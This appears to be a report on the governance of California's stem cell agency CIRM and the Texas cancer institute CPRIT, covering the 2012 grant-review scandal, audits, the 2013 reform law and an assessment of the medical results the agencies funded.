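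Proposition 14 also provides that adopting strategic plans, concept plans and research budgets does not count as a conflict of interest. This reduces the board's legal risk but does not address the bias that concerned the Institute of Medicine, because members can still shape a competition that their employers will enter.

CIRM has improved the last stage of the process. A 20-member subcommittee now votes on awards, and CIRM fills it with the board members least likely to have legal conflicts. In 2022 the agency began publishing the names of board members with conflicts in each round. One early list, for a $48 million training program, included 25 of the 35 members (Jensen, 2022, *Stem cell agency lists own board members with conflicts of interest*).

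Soon after the 2020 vote, UC San Diego's chancellor appointed Larry Goldstein, a stem cell scientist who had received almost $22 million from CIRM, to the agency's board. Goldstein had largely given up research, and CIRM's rules barred him from applying for more money or voting on any application. Aaron Levine, a policy researcher who had served on the Institute of Medicine panel, called him "in many ways, an inspired choice" but thought the appointment would prolong the agency's image problem. Levine also acknowledged that many organizations struggle to find board members who are interested, qualified and independent.

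In a more recent case, Haifaa Abdulhaq, a cancer doctor in Fresno, joined the board in 2021 and told her colleagues that she hoped to establish a cell therapy program in her region. While she served, CIRM developed a grant program for community treatment centers. She resigned on February 1, 2024, to work on an application without a conflict of interest, ahead of the August 15 deadline. Reviewers gave the application 87 points out of 100, and the subcommittee voted 10 to 0 to approve $9 million, with seven members barred from voting, according to Capitol Weekly's *CIRM's ongoing struggle with financial conflicts of interest*.

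CIRM said that Abdulhaq had followed its policies, had not helped develop the program and had not voted on its concept plan. It also pointed out that the money went to a Fresno hospital, although she leads the project. The center will bring advanced treatments to an area whose patients have had to travel to San Francisco or Los Angeles for them, and the high score suggests that the application was strong on its merits. But CIRM has no rule on what board members may do after they leave. She left a little over six months before the deadline, so even a one-year waiting period would have kept her from leading an application in that round.

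## Reviewing grant applications: the 2012 failure at the Texas cancer institute

CPRIT kept grant recipients' employees off its board, but this did not protect it from scandal. It nearly lost all its funding in 2013 because its executives and board had let a few large awards go ahead without proper review.

### The system Alfred Gilman built

Alfred Gilman, a biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1994, became CPRIT's chief scientific officer in 2009. He was also a professor emeritus at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, which competed with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston for CPRIT's money. Only Texans could apply for grants, so Gilman recruited about 100 reviewers from other states, who had no stake in which Texas institution won.

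A research application went through four steps.

1. The applicant filed it through an online portal, and a contractor passed it to the reviewers.
2. A panel of scientists scored it from 1 (best) to 9. Panelists with a connection to the applicant left the discussion, and Gilman attended only to observe and answer questions about procedure.
3. The Scientific Review Council, made up of the panels' chairs, decided which applications to recommend. Its chair was Phillip Sharp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also a Nobel laureate.
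4. CPRIT's executive director, William Gimson, sent a list of recommended grants to the Oversight Committee. By law the board had to follow his list, in his order, unless two-thirds of its members voted to disregard a recommendation.

The last step gave Gimson a great deal of power, because the board would almost certainly approve whatever he put on the list and did not vote on applications he held back.

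### The separate track for companies

Company applications went to a different group, the five-member Commercialization Review Council, under CPRIT's chief commercialization officer, Jerry Cobbs. A company was supposed to pass a scientific review as well as checks of its business prospects, finances and patents.

Council member Robert Young had spent most of his career reviewing ordinary research grants. He told Goldberg (2012), in *Standard Procedures Discarded in Review Of $20 Million in Texas Funds*, that investors look at different things than scientists do and give much more weight to a team's past successes. Weighing past successes this way is sensible when judging a company, but it favors well-known people and doesn't show whether their next idea is good.

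In 2011 Charles Tate, a Houston venture capitalist on CPRIT's board, proposed exempting incubators from scientific review. An incubator helps young companies move products toward the market and chooses many small projects as it goes along. Reviewing each one would have been slow, and the state could judge an incubator's science after a few years of results. The exemption was reasonable for a real incubator, but CPRIT had no good safeguard against an applicant using the label for its own research program.

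### The Houston incubator

Ronald DePinho became president of MD Anderson in 2011 and set up the Institute for Applied Cancer Science, a drug development group inside the cancer center. His wife, Lynda Chin, was its scientific director. Rice University, also in Houston, asked CPRIT for about $2 million for an incubator. According to DePinho, CPRIT's commercial reviewers decided that fall that Rice's plan had merit if the university could find a partner with potential drugs to develop.

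Much of what is known about the next four months comes from Paul Goldberg, editor of the newsletter The Cancer Letter. He talked with Gilman during the dispute and openly took his side, but he also obtained CPRIT's internal emails. Goldberg's *What Is and Isn't a Crime in Texas* cites one in which Chin wrote that the decision to combine the two proposals came at a meeting with Tate on December 1, 2011.

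In early March 2012, Cobbs showed MD Anderson's part of the proposal to Gilman. It was a six-and-a-half-page request for $18 million that named no disease, molecule or drug target. Gilman told him there was nothing to review, and that MD Anderson should apply for a large research grant and supply the missing detail. Cobbs agreed. But on March 14, Gimson emailed Cobbs that Tate had called with concerns about timing and about CPRIT considering the Rice and MD Anderson parts separately.

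MD Anderson had emailed its proposal directly to Cobbs instead of filing it through the portal. Nor had its provost, the official who normally checks research applications, reviewed it. On March 21 the Commercialization Review Council met to consider the proposal, and three of its five members had connections to the applicants:

- Robert Ulrich, the chair, appeared in Rice's part of the proposal and did not vote.
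- Jack Geltosky also appeared in Rice's part. He recused himself from that part but voted on MD Anderson's.
- Young was on the board of a company that DePinho and Chin had founded. He recused himself from the vote, but Cobbs invited him to tell the others about the couple's record.

At most three people, including Geltosky, therefore voted on the $18 million. The Oversight Committee approved the combined $20 million award later that month, after a commercial review that had taken less than three weeks.

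DePinho defended the proposal as a business plan. "Some may choose to call our proposal 'research,'" he wrote to the Houston Chronicle. "We call it business." He said that four knowledgeable people from outside Texas had given it outstanding reviews. MD Anderson also planned to put $75 million of its own money into the institute's projects. Gimson said that CPRIT had followed all its procedures and that its policies let a recused member speak in special cases.

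Sharp's council conceded that CPRIT had "followed the letter of their own law" in treating the proposal as an incubator. But it objected to the classification because the proposal mentioned no product and involved no company. The proposal did list work such as developing new chemistry for proteins that existing drugs could not target. The council also thought the exception was unfair to other Texas scientists, who had sent similar projects through full scientific review.

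The council had the better argument, because a business plan for developing drugs would normally identify at least one possible drug, and Gilman had told Cobbs weeks earlier that this was a research proposal. But a later audit by the University of Texas System found no impropriety in how MD Anderson had handled the application, as The Cancer Letter's *Slamming the Door Part V* acknowledged. DePinho told the newsletter that he had never tried to influence a specific award decision.

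### The research grants left waiting

Gilman was at least as angry that Gimson had kept seven grants off the agenda of the same March meeting. These were multi-investigator awards, CPRIT's largest and most complex research grants, which pay for several laboratories to work together. Reviewers had read 40 applications and recommended these seven, worth nearly $40 million in total.

Gimson told Goldberg that the reason was money. He said that $50 million of commercial awards were coming to the meeting, that the board had been urging him to fund more such awards, and that he could pay for the seven research grants after the new fiscal year began on September 1. But Gilman had told the reviewers that Gimson feared board members would object to how much of the money was going to UT Southwestern. Sharp's council took this as an accusation that Gilman had biased the results toward his old institution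 with the council members' help.

Both explanations could be true, since a tight budget is a convenient reason to postpone grants the board might dislike. Either way, Gimson gave seven proposals that had won a hard competition lower priority than one that no scientific panel had seen.

Gilman sent his resignation letter on May 8, 2012, but set his departure for October 12. He wanted to argue for the delayed grants at the board's July meeting and to see one more round of applications through review. He also warned that if the board rejected the scientists' recommendations, the effect on peer review would be "fatal". Six days later, all eight members of Sharp's council signed a letter supporting him.

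CPRIT rescinded the incubator award in May, after MD Anderson's institute asked to resubmit its proposal for both scientific and commercial review, so the $18 million never reached Houston. By June, CPRIT had promised to have out-of-state scientists evaluate similar proposals and to hire a compliance officer, according to the Texas Tribune's *After Controversy, CPRIT Meets to Chart Future*.

Despite these promises, Sharp and dozens of other reviewers resigned when Gilman left in October. The Scientist reported that all eight council members and roughly 100 reviewers had left. The Cancer Letter's *How Al Got It Right* gives a lower count, with more than half of the reviewers leaving and one council member, Richard Kolodner, staying. J. Wade Harper of Harvard Medical School, who resigned, said that awards to companies left more room for favoritism and politics than awards to university researchers.

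The board's chairman, Jimmy Mansour, made matters worse by accidentally sending one departing scientist an email that belittled the reviewers, according to the Cancer History Project (2016). He seems to have underestimated how much CPRIT needed them. Outside reviewers do not vote on an institute's budget or rules, but the institute cannot run a credible grant competition without them. Texas could not easily hire replacements while the dispute was in the news.

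### The Peloton award and the trial of Jerry Cobbs

In November 2012, CPRIT disclosed that in 2010 it had awarded $11 million to a Dallas company, Peloton Therapeutics, without any of the required reviews of its science or business. Gimson had signed the grant. The incubator's application, by contrast, had gone through a commercial panel.

Steven McKnight, the head of biochemistry at UT Southwestern, had founded the company, then called Damascus Pharmaceuticals. Prosecutors found no evidence that it had sought special treatment or knew about the missing reviews. Two venture funds had invested $18 million in it, and scientists familiar with the company told Goldberg it would easily have passed review. They were probably right, since its work later led to an approved cancer drug. But CPRIT could not have known that in 2010, and without reviews it would have funded a weaker company just as easily.

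In December 2013, a Travis County grand jury indicted Cobbs on a charge of deceiving two colleagues into completing the grant, a felony punishable by five to 99 years in prison. At the trial, prosecutors argued that he had fallen far behind CPRIT's other program heads in getting grants approved and feared for his job. His lawyers said that he had made an honest mistake after six months in a new post, working away from the main office, and that his colleagues had never asked him whether the reviews had taken place.

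The jury acquitted Cobbs on August 25, 2015, the Texas Tribune (2015) reported. Both sides accepted that Peloton had not gone through proper review, so the jury had to decide whether Cobbs had deceived anyone. Gilman thought the error did not deserve a felony charge. The grand jury had also looked at the incubator and a clinical trials network that CPRIT had funded, but charged nobody over either. Cobbs was the only official whom prosecutors charged.

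### The state audit

The Texas State Auditor's Office, in *An Audit Report on Grant Management* (2013), identified three awards with serious problems in how CPRIT had evaluated them. The Texas Tribune's *State Audit Exposes More Problems at Cancer Institute* put their total at about $56.3 million. Two were the Peloton and Houston incubator awards. The third, a $25.2 million research grant to the Statewide Clinical Trials Network of Texas (CTNeT), was CPRIT's largest single grant at the time.

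CPRIT originally made the CTNeT award to MD Anderson in June 2010. The network did not exist until August, and CPRIT signed an agreement with it in September. Auditors could not establish what allowed CPRIT to transfer the award to the network, and CPRIT had no record that the scientific council had recommended the application. Reviewers had scored the application 4.64. In a sample of 44 other applications, auditors found nine that CPRIT had turned down despite better scores.

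CPRIT's leaders also helped run the network, CTNeT. Gimson and the chair and vice chair of CPRIT's board interviewed and hired CTNeT's chief operating officer, and Gimson and CPRIT's chief scientific officer sat on CTNeT's board of directors. Gilman was chief scientific officer throughout the period the auditors examined, and CTNeT's grant was a research grant. The research side of CPRIT also had weak controls, so the scandal was not simply a conflict between honest scientists and politicians and investors.

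The auditors found problems well beyond these three awards:

- **Matching funds.** CPRIT took recipients' word that they had the matching funds the Texas constitution requires, equal to half of each research grant. MD Anderson, UT Southwestern and Baylor College of Medicine, which together had $402.4 million in awards, counted their general cancer research funding, whether or not they spent it on the projects CPRIT was paying for.
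- **Payments.** CPRIT's policy was to reimburse expenses, but it paid 10 recipients $40.2 million in advance. It also lacked invoices, time sheets or similar records for 85 of the 101 reimbursements that auditors tested.
- **Monitoring.** CPRIT had set up a process for checking recipients' finances but had not used it on any of 487 grants, worth about $683 million. In a sample of 20 progress reports that were due, 12 had not arrived.
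- **Recruitment grants.** CPRIT had awarded $184.9 million to help universities hire 60 researchers. The only record of each review was a one-page summary.

Tom Luce, a Dallas lawyer on CPRIT's board, had told the Texas Tribune in December that the agency had done much right but had "screwed up a couple of grants". The audit partly supports him on the choice of grants. Auditors compared scores with decisions for 218 applications and found only four whose scores did not fit a recommendation for funding. But checks on how money was handled after the award were routinely weak, so the problems there were not limited to a couple of grants.

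Margaret Kripke, a former MD Anderson provost who succeeded Gilman, did not think anyone had acted maliciously. She said CPRIT's staff had been in a hurry to get money to researchers and had never written down many of their procedures. That may explain the missing paperwork, but not the haste over the incubator, which came more than two years after CPRIT began reviewing applications.

### How the state used its control of the money

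Gimson resigned on December 11, 2012, about an hour after CPRIT announced Kripke's appointment. Later that month, Governor Rick Perry and the leaders of the two legislative chambers wrote to CPRIT calling for a moratorium on new grants. BioCentury's *CPRIT places moratorium on new grants* (2012) reported that CPRIT agreed. The three officials appointed most of the board, and the legislature was about to write the next budget, so CPRIT could hardly have refused.

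The moratorium held up $183 million in grants that the board had already approved, including grants to scientists who had followed every rule. The total was more than three times the value of the three disputed awards. In March 2013 the state's leaders released 25 grants for recruiting researchers, whom universities risked losing to other employers. In July, CPRIT withdrew companies' pending applications and invited them to apply again without a fee, according to Xconomy's *Texas Cancer Agency Withdraws Pending Startup Funding Applications* (2013).

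Kripke had expected to start replacing the reviewers at once, but the moratorium prevented her. She spent most of her first year helping to rewrite CPRIT's rules, which grew from 40 pages to more than 120. Wayne Roberts, a state budget expert who took over from Gimson, accepted all 42 of the auditors' recommendations.

Legislators had made CPRIT's next budget depend on reform. Senator Jane Nelson and Representative Jim Keffer, who had worked on the law that created CPRIT in 2007, wrote the reform bill, Senate Bill 149. It passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 140 to 3.

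The state's leaders lifted the moratorium on October 30, 2013, about ten months after it began. Roberts then began finalizing contracts for more than $168 million in grants that the board had approved in 2012. CPRIT continued to fund companies, although the scandal had centered on awards to business. In February 2014, it awarded up to $63.2 million to six companies and $22.9 million for academic research and training, according to BioCentury's *CPRIT awards $63.2 million to cancer companies* (2014).

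### What the 2013 law changed

The table sets the main provisions of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 149* beside the failures they addressed.

| What had gone wrong | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Peloton received a grant without any review. | The chief executive must sign an affidavit for every recommended grant, describing its peer review and giving its score. A chief compliance officer must check each proposal before the board sees it. |
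| Gimson decided which applications reached the board. | A committee of four CPRIT executives and the state health commissioner makes recommendations by majority vote. It must base them substantially on the reviewers' ranking, which the reviewers also send to the board. |
| The board had to accept a recommendation unless two-thirds objected. | Two-thirds of the members voting must approve each grant. |
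| A recused member briefed the incubator's reviewers. | Recused members may not join the discussion or see information about the application. |
| CPRIT executives sat on CTNeT's board and had offices on the campuses of universities that received grants. | The law bans both practices. |
| A private foundation added to executives' pay, and CPRIT did not know who its donors were. | Donors cannot receive grants. CPRIT must check applicants against a list of donors, and gifts may no longer supplement salaries. |
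| CPRIT did not check matching funds or chase late reports. | CPRIT must review recipients' evidence of matching funds every year and track overdue reports. |

In the Peloton case, Cobbs's lawyers could argue that nobody had asked him about the reviews. The affidavit is a simple remedy, because the chief executive must now swear that the reviews took place and so has to ask about them.

Earlier state budgets had barred the foundation's donors from receiving grants, but CPRIT could not enforce the rule because it did not get the donors' names. The 2013 law opened the foundation's records to the public.

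The law dissolved the old board, and the three state leaders chose new people, though they could have reappointed the old members. The law also cut the board from 11 seats to nine by removing the state comptroller and the attorney general. Greg Abbott, then the attorney general, had been on the board while his office was investigating CPRIT. Each of the three leaders must now appoint at least one doctor or scientist with experience in cancer or public health. Board members may no longer own any part of an organization that receives CPRIT money; previously they could own up to 5 percent.

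Some provisions were weaker than they looked. Universities must contribute 50 cents for each research dollar from CPRIT, but they can count part of their unpaid overhead toward this match. For example, if a university could charge a federal agency 50 cents of overhead per research dollar and CPRIT pays only 5 cents, the university may count the other 45 cents as its own contribution. It then almost meets the requirement without any new money. Allowing this made the rule clearer and easier to obey, but reduced what the state gets from it.

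The bill also did not expressly require laboratory scientists to review every incubator or company proposal. The affidavit would show if this review had not taken place, but that would help only if the board cared. Board members now serve "at the pleasure" of the politicians who appoint them, which makes it easier to remove a careless member, but also one who resists pressure to fund a favored project.

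### The record since the restart

Kolodner became head of the rebuilt review council, and Gilman encouraged other scientists to join. One of them, Tom Curran, told The Cancer Letter he had not seen "the slightest hint of politics" in CPRIT's decisions. Kripke said she had changed very little of substance in Gilman's review system. Both were insiders, but scientists who had watched colleagues resign in protest had good reason to be wary of returning.

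Later audits have had much less dramatic findings. The Texas Comptroller (2018) reviewed CPRIT's payroll, purchases and travel for fiscal year 2017 and found a weakness in how the agency processed its spending. CPRIT's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Internal Audit Report* (2025) recorded that the agency had resolved all earlier findings on its communications and general computer controls. These audits dealt with administration, so they provide little evidence about whether CPRIT now chooses grants well.

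CPRIT appears to use the 2013 rules. In August 2024, for example, its staff asked the board to consider five conflict-of-interest waivers, which the law allows in exceptional circumstances if the board votes on them in public. A full sunset review would be a better test, but CPRIT does not seem to have had one yet. The Sunset Commission's *Texas Cancer Council* shows that the commission last reviewed CPRIT's predecessor in 1998–99.

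### Warning signs before May 2012

The missing Peloton reviews would probably have come to light even if Gilman had not made the incubator a public scandal, because the state had scheduled its audit before he resigned. Goldberg believed they would have stayed hidden. An overseer could have looked for problems before the scandal or the audit. The table lists what an overseer could have found and a check that could have revealed it.

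| When | Warning sign | A check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| From the early years | Executives in charge of reviews had offices at universities that received grants, and a foundation with undisclosed donors supplemented salaries. | Ask where the executives work and who else pays them. |
| 2010 | CTNeT won CPRIT's largest grant with a worse score than some rejected applications, and did not exist when CPRIT made the award. | Compare the scores of funded and rejected applications, and explain every exception. |
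| 2010 | Peloton received $11 million with no reviews on file. | Match every award to a review record before paying. |
| 2011 | A board member proposed exempting incubators from scientific review. | Ask who would benefit, and what would count as an incubator. |
| From September 2011 | Most of the progress reports in the auditors' sample were missing. | Count overdue reports every quarter. |
| March 2012 | Gimson held back seven recommended research grants while a new proposal reached the board within weeks. | Give the board the reviewers' full list, with reasons for any omission. |

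A friend warned Gilman that people who want to exploit a large public fund "lie low for two or three years" while they learn how it works. The incubator's timing fits that pattern, but CTNeT and Peloton received their awards in 2010, when CPRIT was making its first grants. An overseer who waited a few years before scrutinizing the new agency would have missed both.

The checks would also have had to cover individual awards, because CPRIT's overall figures would have looked healthy, with only four mismatches among the 218 applications that auditors tested. Matching awards to review records would have caught the Peloton award immediately, at almost no cost. It might not have caught the incubator award, because the incubator had gone through a commercial review and CPRIT's rules exempted it from a scientific one. The best chance to stop that award was in 2011, when the board could have limited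 the exemption to incubators that served outside companies.

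## Judging the scientific and medical results

CPRIT's 2013 rules make it much harder for an application to skip review, but careful review does not prove that the research helped anyone. To judge that, an evaluator needs to know what happened after a grant, how much of it the grant caused, and what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. The agencies' own records mostly cover the first of these.

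Suppose a state grants $10 million to a project that could give patients 1,000 extra years of healthy life. If the project had a 20 percent chance of success without the grant and a 30 percent chance with it, the grant's expected contribution is 100 years. An agency that claimed all 1,000 years after a success would overstate its contribution tenfold. If $10 million of cancer screening would have produced 150 years, the state could have done better by paying for that instead, even though the treatment worked.

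The kind of result an agency reports also matters. Papers, laboratories and newly hired scientists are outputs, which show that the money paid for research. Clinical steps, such as starting a trial or winning approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), are closer to what voters wanted, though most drugs that enter trials never reach patients. Both institutes aim to improve health, which is much harder to measure.

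### What the agencies count

The table gives recent totals. Most of the CIRM figures come from its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) and run to June 30, 2025. CIRM's *How California Built a Global Powerhouse in Stem Cell and Gene Therapy* (2026) gives its number of grants. For Texas, CPRIT's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives the number of grants, and a May 2026 CPRIT summary gives the trial figures. The other Texas figures come from Mega Doctor News' *Texas Pours $103 Million into New Cancer Grants and Clinical Trial Expansion*, published the same month.

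| Count | CIRM | CPRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Money awarded | $4.6 billion | More than $4.1 billion |
| Grants | Almost 1,500 | 2,148 (August 2025) |
| Clinical trials | 116 | 452 trials or studies |
| Participants | More than 4,300 | 72,559 |
| People trained or recruited | More than 4,600 interns, fellows and other trainees | 351 researchers recruited to Texas |
| Prevention services | Outside its mission | 11.8 million |

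CIRM's trials have enrolled an average of about 37 people each. Trials of that size are usually early and mainly test whether a treatment is safe. CPRIT's average is about 160, but its count includes "studies" as well as trials, so the figures are not comparable.

Agencies report some results to which their funding contributed very little. CIRM's annual report features Paul Edmonds, a patient at City of Hope near Los Angeles, who went into remission from both HIV and leukemia after a stem cell transplant. A network of clinics that CIRM supports had helped with ethics approval, donor coordination and blood analysis. CIRM fairly describes this role as behind the scenes, but a reader who skims the report could credit the remission to CIRM's research.

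The trial count also includes trials that have stalled. *Portfolio Assessment and Progressions* (Taylor, Noblin and Canet-Avilés, 2025) describes an internal audit of awards open since September 2024. CIRM's staff examined the 32 of 67 clinical awards that had fallen more than four months behind or seemed unlikely to advance. They sent formal notices about 14 and ended three. One of the three was 42 months late because of slow enrolment, a change in the standard treatment for the disease, and the pandemic. Delays like these are common in medical research and do not prove that CIRM chose badly. The audit, and CIRM's willingness to end awards, are a good sign about its supervision.

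In 2024 CIRM adopted numerical goals for its remaining money. It wants four to seven rare-disease treatments to reach the point of applying for FDA approval, and 15 to 20 treatments for diseases that affect Californians to reach late-stage trials. It first projected that this would take six to ten years. These goals are more useful than a count of grants because people can check whether CIRM has met them, but they still measure clinical progress rather than benefit to patients.

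### The 2004 promises and the first approval

Proposition 71, officially the California Stem Cell Research and Cures Act, listed cancer, diabetes, heart disease, Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and spinal cord injuries among the conditions that stem cells could "potentially" treat or cure. The campaign's advertisements were more emotional and featured the actors Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, and Christopher Reeve, who had been paralyzed in a riding accident. The measure did not promise a cure by any date, but many voters must have expected treatments for common diseases.

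CIRM did not get the first FDA approval that it counts as its own until March 26, 2026. The product, Kresladi, treats severe leukocyte adhesion deficiency-I (LAD-I), a rare inherited disease in which white blood cells lack a protein called CD18 and cannot fight infections properly. Doctors take a child's blood stem cells, use a modified virus to add a working copy of the gene for CD18, and return the cells to the child. The FDA approved it for children who have no matching bone marrow donor, according to CIRM's *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved* (2026).

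The evidence comes from nine patients. UCLA Health's *Gene therapy restores immune function and extends lives of children* reported that all of them produced enough CD18 after treatment and had far fewer severe infections. The researchers saw no severe side effects from the gene therapy. Longer follow-up is still needed to confirm the benefit, according to RegMedNet's *FDA approves LAD-I gene therapy*.

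CIRM gave the developer of Kresladi, Rocket Pharmaceuticals, $5,867,085 for the part of the trial at UCLA. CIRM acknowledged that other funders paid for the sites in London and Madrid. The award was about 0.13 percent of the $4.6 billion CIRM had approved. That share is too small for critics to say that California paid the whole sum for one drug, or for supporters to use Kresladi to justify the rest.

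Compared with the campaign's claims, this is a modest record for 21 years. By March 2026, no treatment that CIRM counted had been approved for diabetes, Parkinson's, Alzheimer's or spinal cord injury. CIRM's defenders can point out that treatments normally take a decade or more to develop, that lawsuits delayed its money, and that it spent heavily on training and buildings at first. These are good reasons for the delay, but the campaign should have made more cautious claims in 2004 because of them.

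Kresladi uses the patient's own blood stem cells, and the federal government had been willing to fund research on those all along. The treatments in the next three cases don't come from embryonic stem cells either. CIRM's clearest medical results so far have therefore come from outside embryonic stem cell research, which California created the agency to support when federal funding was restricted.

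### ADA-SCID: a successful trial without a product

Children with ADA-SCID lack the enzyme adenosine deaminase and have almost no working immune system. Without treatment, the disease usually kills them within about two years. Donald Kohn of UCLA helped develop a gene therapy that adds a working gene for the enzyme to a child's blood stem cells. CIRM helped pay for the work.

Between 2012 and 2019, doctors gave the therapy to 62 children. Dunlap (2025) reported in *Gene therapy delivers lasting immune protection in children with rare disorder* that it restored immune function in 59 of them. All 62 were alive at the latest follow-up, a median of seven and a half years after treatment. Event-free survival, meaning survival without a rescue transplant, a return to enzyme treatment or a second gene therapy, was 95 percent. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Long-term outcomes of lentiviral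 gene therapy for ADA-deficient severe combined immunodeficiency* (2025), 98 percent of patients could stop taking replacement antibodies, and no treatment failed after the first year.

The trials had no untreated control group, which would have been unethical, but the disease is so dangerous without treatment that there is little doubt the therapy works. It is less certain that it works better than the other treatments, which are enzyme injections, bone marrow transplants and an older gene therapy that already had marketing approval in Europe. In an analysis of 43 patients given the older therapy, all were alive after a median of five years, and 88 percent had gone two years without needing a transplant or long-term enzyme treatment. The two groups of children differed, so the gap between 95 and 88 percent is weak evidence that the newer therapy is better.

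CIRM also cannot take credit for the whole benefit. Teams at UCLA, University College London and Great Ormond Street Hospital developed the therapy together, according to the hospital's *Landmark gene therapy study shows safety for children* (2025). The US National Institutes of Health also funded the trials. The work might well have gone ahead without California's money, though perhaps more slowly or with fewer patients.

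Despite these results, the therapy was not on the US market in March 2026, when Kresladi became the first of Kohn's gene therapies to win FDA approval. The main obstacle was commercial. Very few children are born with ADA-SCID, so a company is unlikely to recover the cost of setting up manufacturing and applying for approval. Orchard Therapeutics had licensed the therapy but stopped investing in it in 2020 to concentrate on other products, and later returned the rights.

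CIRM's case for funding rare-disease research is that large drug companies neglect these diseases for this reason. The ADA-SCID example supports that case but also shows that paying for the trial may not be enough. CIRM now wants a plan for access and affordability for every treatment that is ready to apply for approval. Such a plan would help only if it named someone willing to make the product.

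### Fedratinib: early help for someone else's drug

The San Diego company TargeGen developed fedratinib, a pill for myelofibrosis, a cancer in which scar tissue replaces the bone marrow. In 2008 Catriona Jamieson of UC San Diego published laboratory research showing that the compound could stop the overproduction of blood cells in a related disorder. CIRM funded her study in part, according to UC San Diego (2008). A parallel study at Harvard had similar results, which might have been enough to justify taking the drug into trials even if Jamieson had never received the grant.

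Sanofi bought TargeGen in 2010 for up to $635 million, according to *Once shelved as too risky, blood cancer drug discovered in San Diego* (2019). In 2013 the FDA halted trials of fedratinib because eight of the 608 people who had taken it, or 1.3 percent, had symptoms of a dangerous brain disorder, and Sanofi dropped the drug. Investigators later found no evidence that fedratinib directly caused the disorder, and the FDA lifted its hold in 2017. CIRM credits Jamieson's "relentless efforts" with helping to bring the drug to patients.

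In August 2019, the FDA approved fedratinib for myelofibrosis, a disease that can painfully enlarge the spleen, based on a trial with 289 patients (FDA 2019). The spleen shrank by at least 35 percent in 37 percent of patients on the approved dose, compared with 1 percent on a placebo. The label carries a prominent warning about a brain disorder.

Whether California paid for an approved drug therefore depends on how "paid for" is defined. When the LAD-I therapy was approved, CIRM (2026) called it the first approved therapy the agency had funded, so CIRM evidently did not count fedratinib. CIRM deserves credit for that restraint, because it funded some of the science behind fedratinib while companies paid for most of the development. But an evaluator who ignored such contributions would undervalue basic research, which nearly always reaches patients through other people's products. It seems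 fairest to list fedratinib as having some CIRM support and to specify that support.

### Magrolimab: a $4.9 billion sale and three failed trials

In 2020, the year of CIRM's renewal campaign, magrolimab would have looked like a much bigger success than either gene therapy. Some cancer cells carry a protein called CD47 that signals immune cells not to eat them. Irv Weissman's laboratory at Stanford developed magrolimab, an antibody that blocks the signal, and the company Forty Seven took it into trials. CIRM supported trials in blood cancers and solid tumors. Gilead Sciences bought Forty Seven in 2020 for $4.9 billion, and analysts thought the drug might work against a wide range of cancers, according to Fierce Biotech.

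Gilead had encouraging results from small early trials. It then ran larger trials that compared patients who received magrolimab with patients who did not.

- In July 2023 Gilead stopped the ENHANCE trial, in patients with high-risk myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow cancers.
- Later that year it dropped ENHANCE-2, in patients with acute myeloid leukemia and a particular gene mutation, because an independent analysis found the drug unlikely to improve survival, as BioSpace's *Gilead Axes Phase III Magrolimab Trial Based on Disappointing Data* reported.
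- In February 2024 it ended ENHANCE-3, in other patients with the same leukemia. Adding magrolimab to two standard drugs had shown no prospect of helping and had increased the risk of death, Gilead (2024) announced.

Gilead then stopped developing the drug for blood cancer, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gilead ends blood cancer path for troubled CD47 med*, and later dropped its solid tumor studies too. Capitol Weekly reported that Stanford had already received $67 million from the sale of the company.

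The large sale, promising patient data and famous laboratory that an evaluator could have cited in 2020 were not health gains. The sale price reflected Gilead's forecast of what the drug would earn, and that forecast was wrong, which is a reason not to count a sale as a medical result. The error doesn't make CIRM's decision to support the research a bad one, since Gilead's experts made the same mistake with later data. CIRM's *Forty Seven Inc* lists both of the company's trial awards at $0, so CIRM's own records are little help in working out what California spent on the company.

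The same caution applies to CIRM's most promising current work, since magrolimab also looked good in early trials before failing in larger ones. Neurona Therapeutics, of South San Francisco, is testing a treatment for severe epilepsy that injects nerve cells grown from human stem cells into the brain. CIRM has supported the treatment from laboratory research through early clinical trials, so it has a much stronger claim to have made a difference here than with fedratinib. According to CIRM's annual report, patients had substantial and lasting reductions in seizures, and the company is planning a larger trial.

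### Belzutifan and the award without review

The Texas drug with the best results, belzutifan, came from Peloton Therapeutics, which received $11 million from CPRIT in 2010 without any of the required reviews. Peloton worked on HIF-2α, a protein that helps cells adapt to low oxygen and can drive the growth of kidney cancer. According to UT Southwestern, Steven McKnight and David Russell discovered the protein there in the 1990s, more than a decade before CPRIT made its first grant. Scientists there later found a cavity in the protein that a drug could fit into, and Peloton's research led to belzutifan. Merck bought the company in 2019 for $1.05 billion upfront, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

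The FDA first approved belzutifan in August 2021, for tumors caused by von Hippel-Lindau disease, an inherited disorder. The trial had 61 patients and no comparison group. Fierce Pharma reported that kidney tumors shrank substantially or disappeared in 49 percent of the patients, and more than half of these responses lasted over a year. Of the patients who also had tumors in the brain or spinal cord, 63 percent responded.

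In December 2023 the FDA extended the approval to advanced kidney cancer that had resisted other drugs. This time researchers had compared belzutifan directly with an older drug, everolimus. Tumors responded in 22 percent of patients on belzutifan and 4 percent on everolimus, according to Jotup's *FDA Approves Merck's WELIREG® (belzutifan)*. A response means a tumor has shrunk, which may or may not help a patient live longer. Toni Choueiri and colleagues reported in *Belzutifan versus Everolimus for Advanced Renal-Cell Carcinoma* (2024) that belzutifan delayed the cancer's growth in the trial but did not significantly lengthen survival.

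The most recent approval may matter to more patients. On June 12, 2026, the FDA approved belzutifan with pembrolizumab, another cancer drug, for patients at higher risk of their kidney cancer coming back after surgery (FDA, 2026). In a trial of 1,841 patients, those who received both drugs went longer without a recurrence or death than those who received pembrolizumab and a placebo (Pharmacy Times, *FDA Approves Belzutifan Plus Pembrolizumab for Adjuvant Treatment*).

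Belzutifan is a medical success, and CPRIT backed Peloton early. CPRIT's grant was more than a third of the $29 million that Peloton received from CPRIT and two venture funds. It is unknown whether Peloton would have found the money elsewhere, but its strong science and private backers gave it a better chance than most companies. Even if CPRIT made a real difference, much of the credit belongs to research that UT Southwestern did before CPRIT existed. According to UT Southwestern, the National Cancer Institute also funded later work there on how the drug acts in kidney tumors.

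The drug's success shows that CPRIT did not waste the $11 million it awarded Peloton without review. It is almost no evidence about whether skipping review was safe, because a bad decision can still turn out well. To test whether review improves choices, an evaluator would need to compare many awards made with and without it, and Peloton is only one.

### Recruits and prevention services

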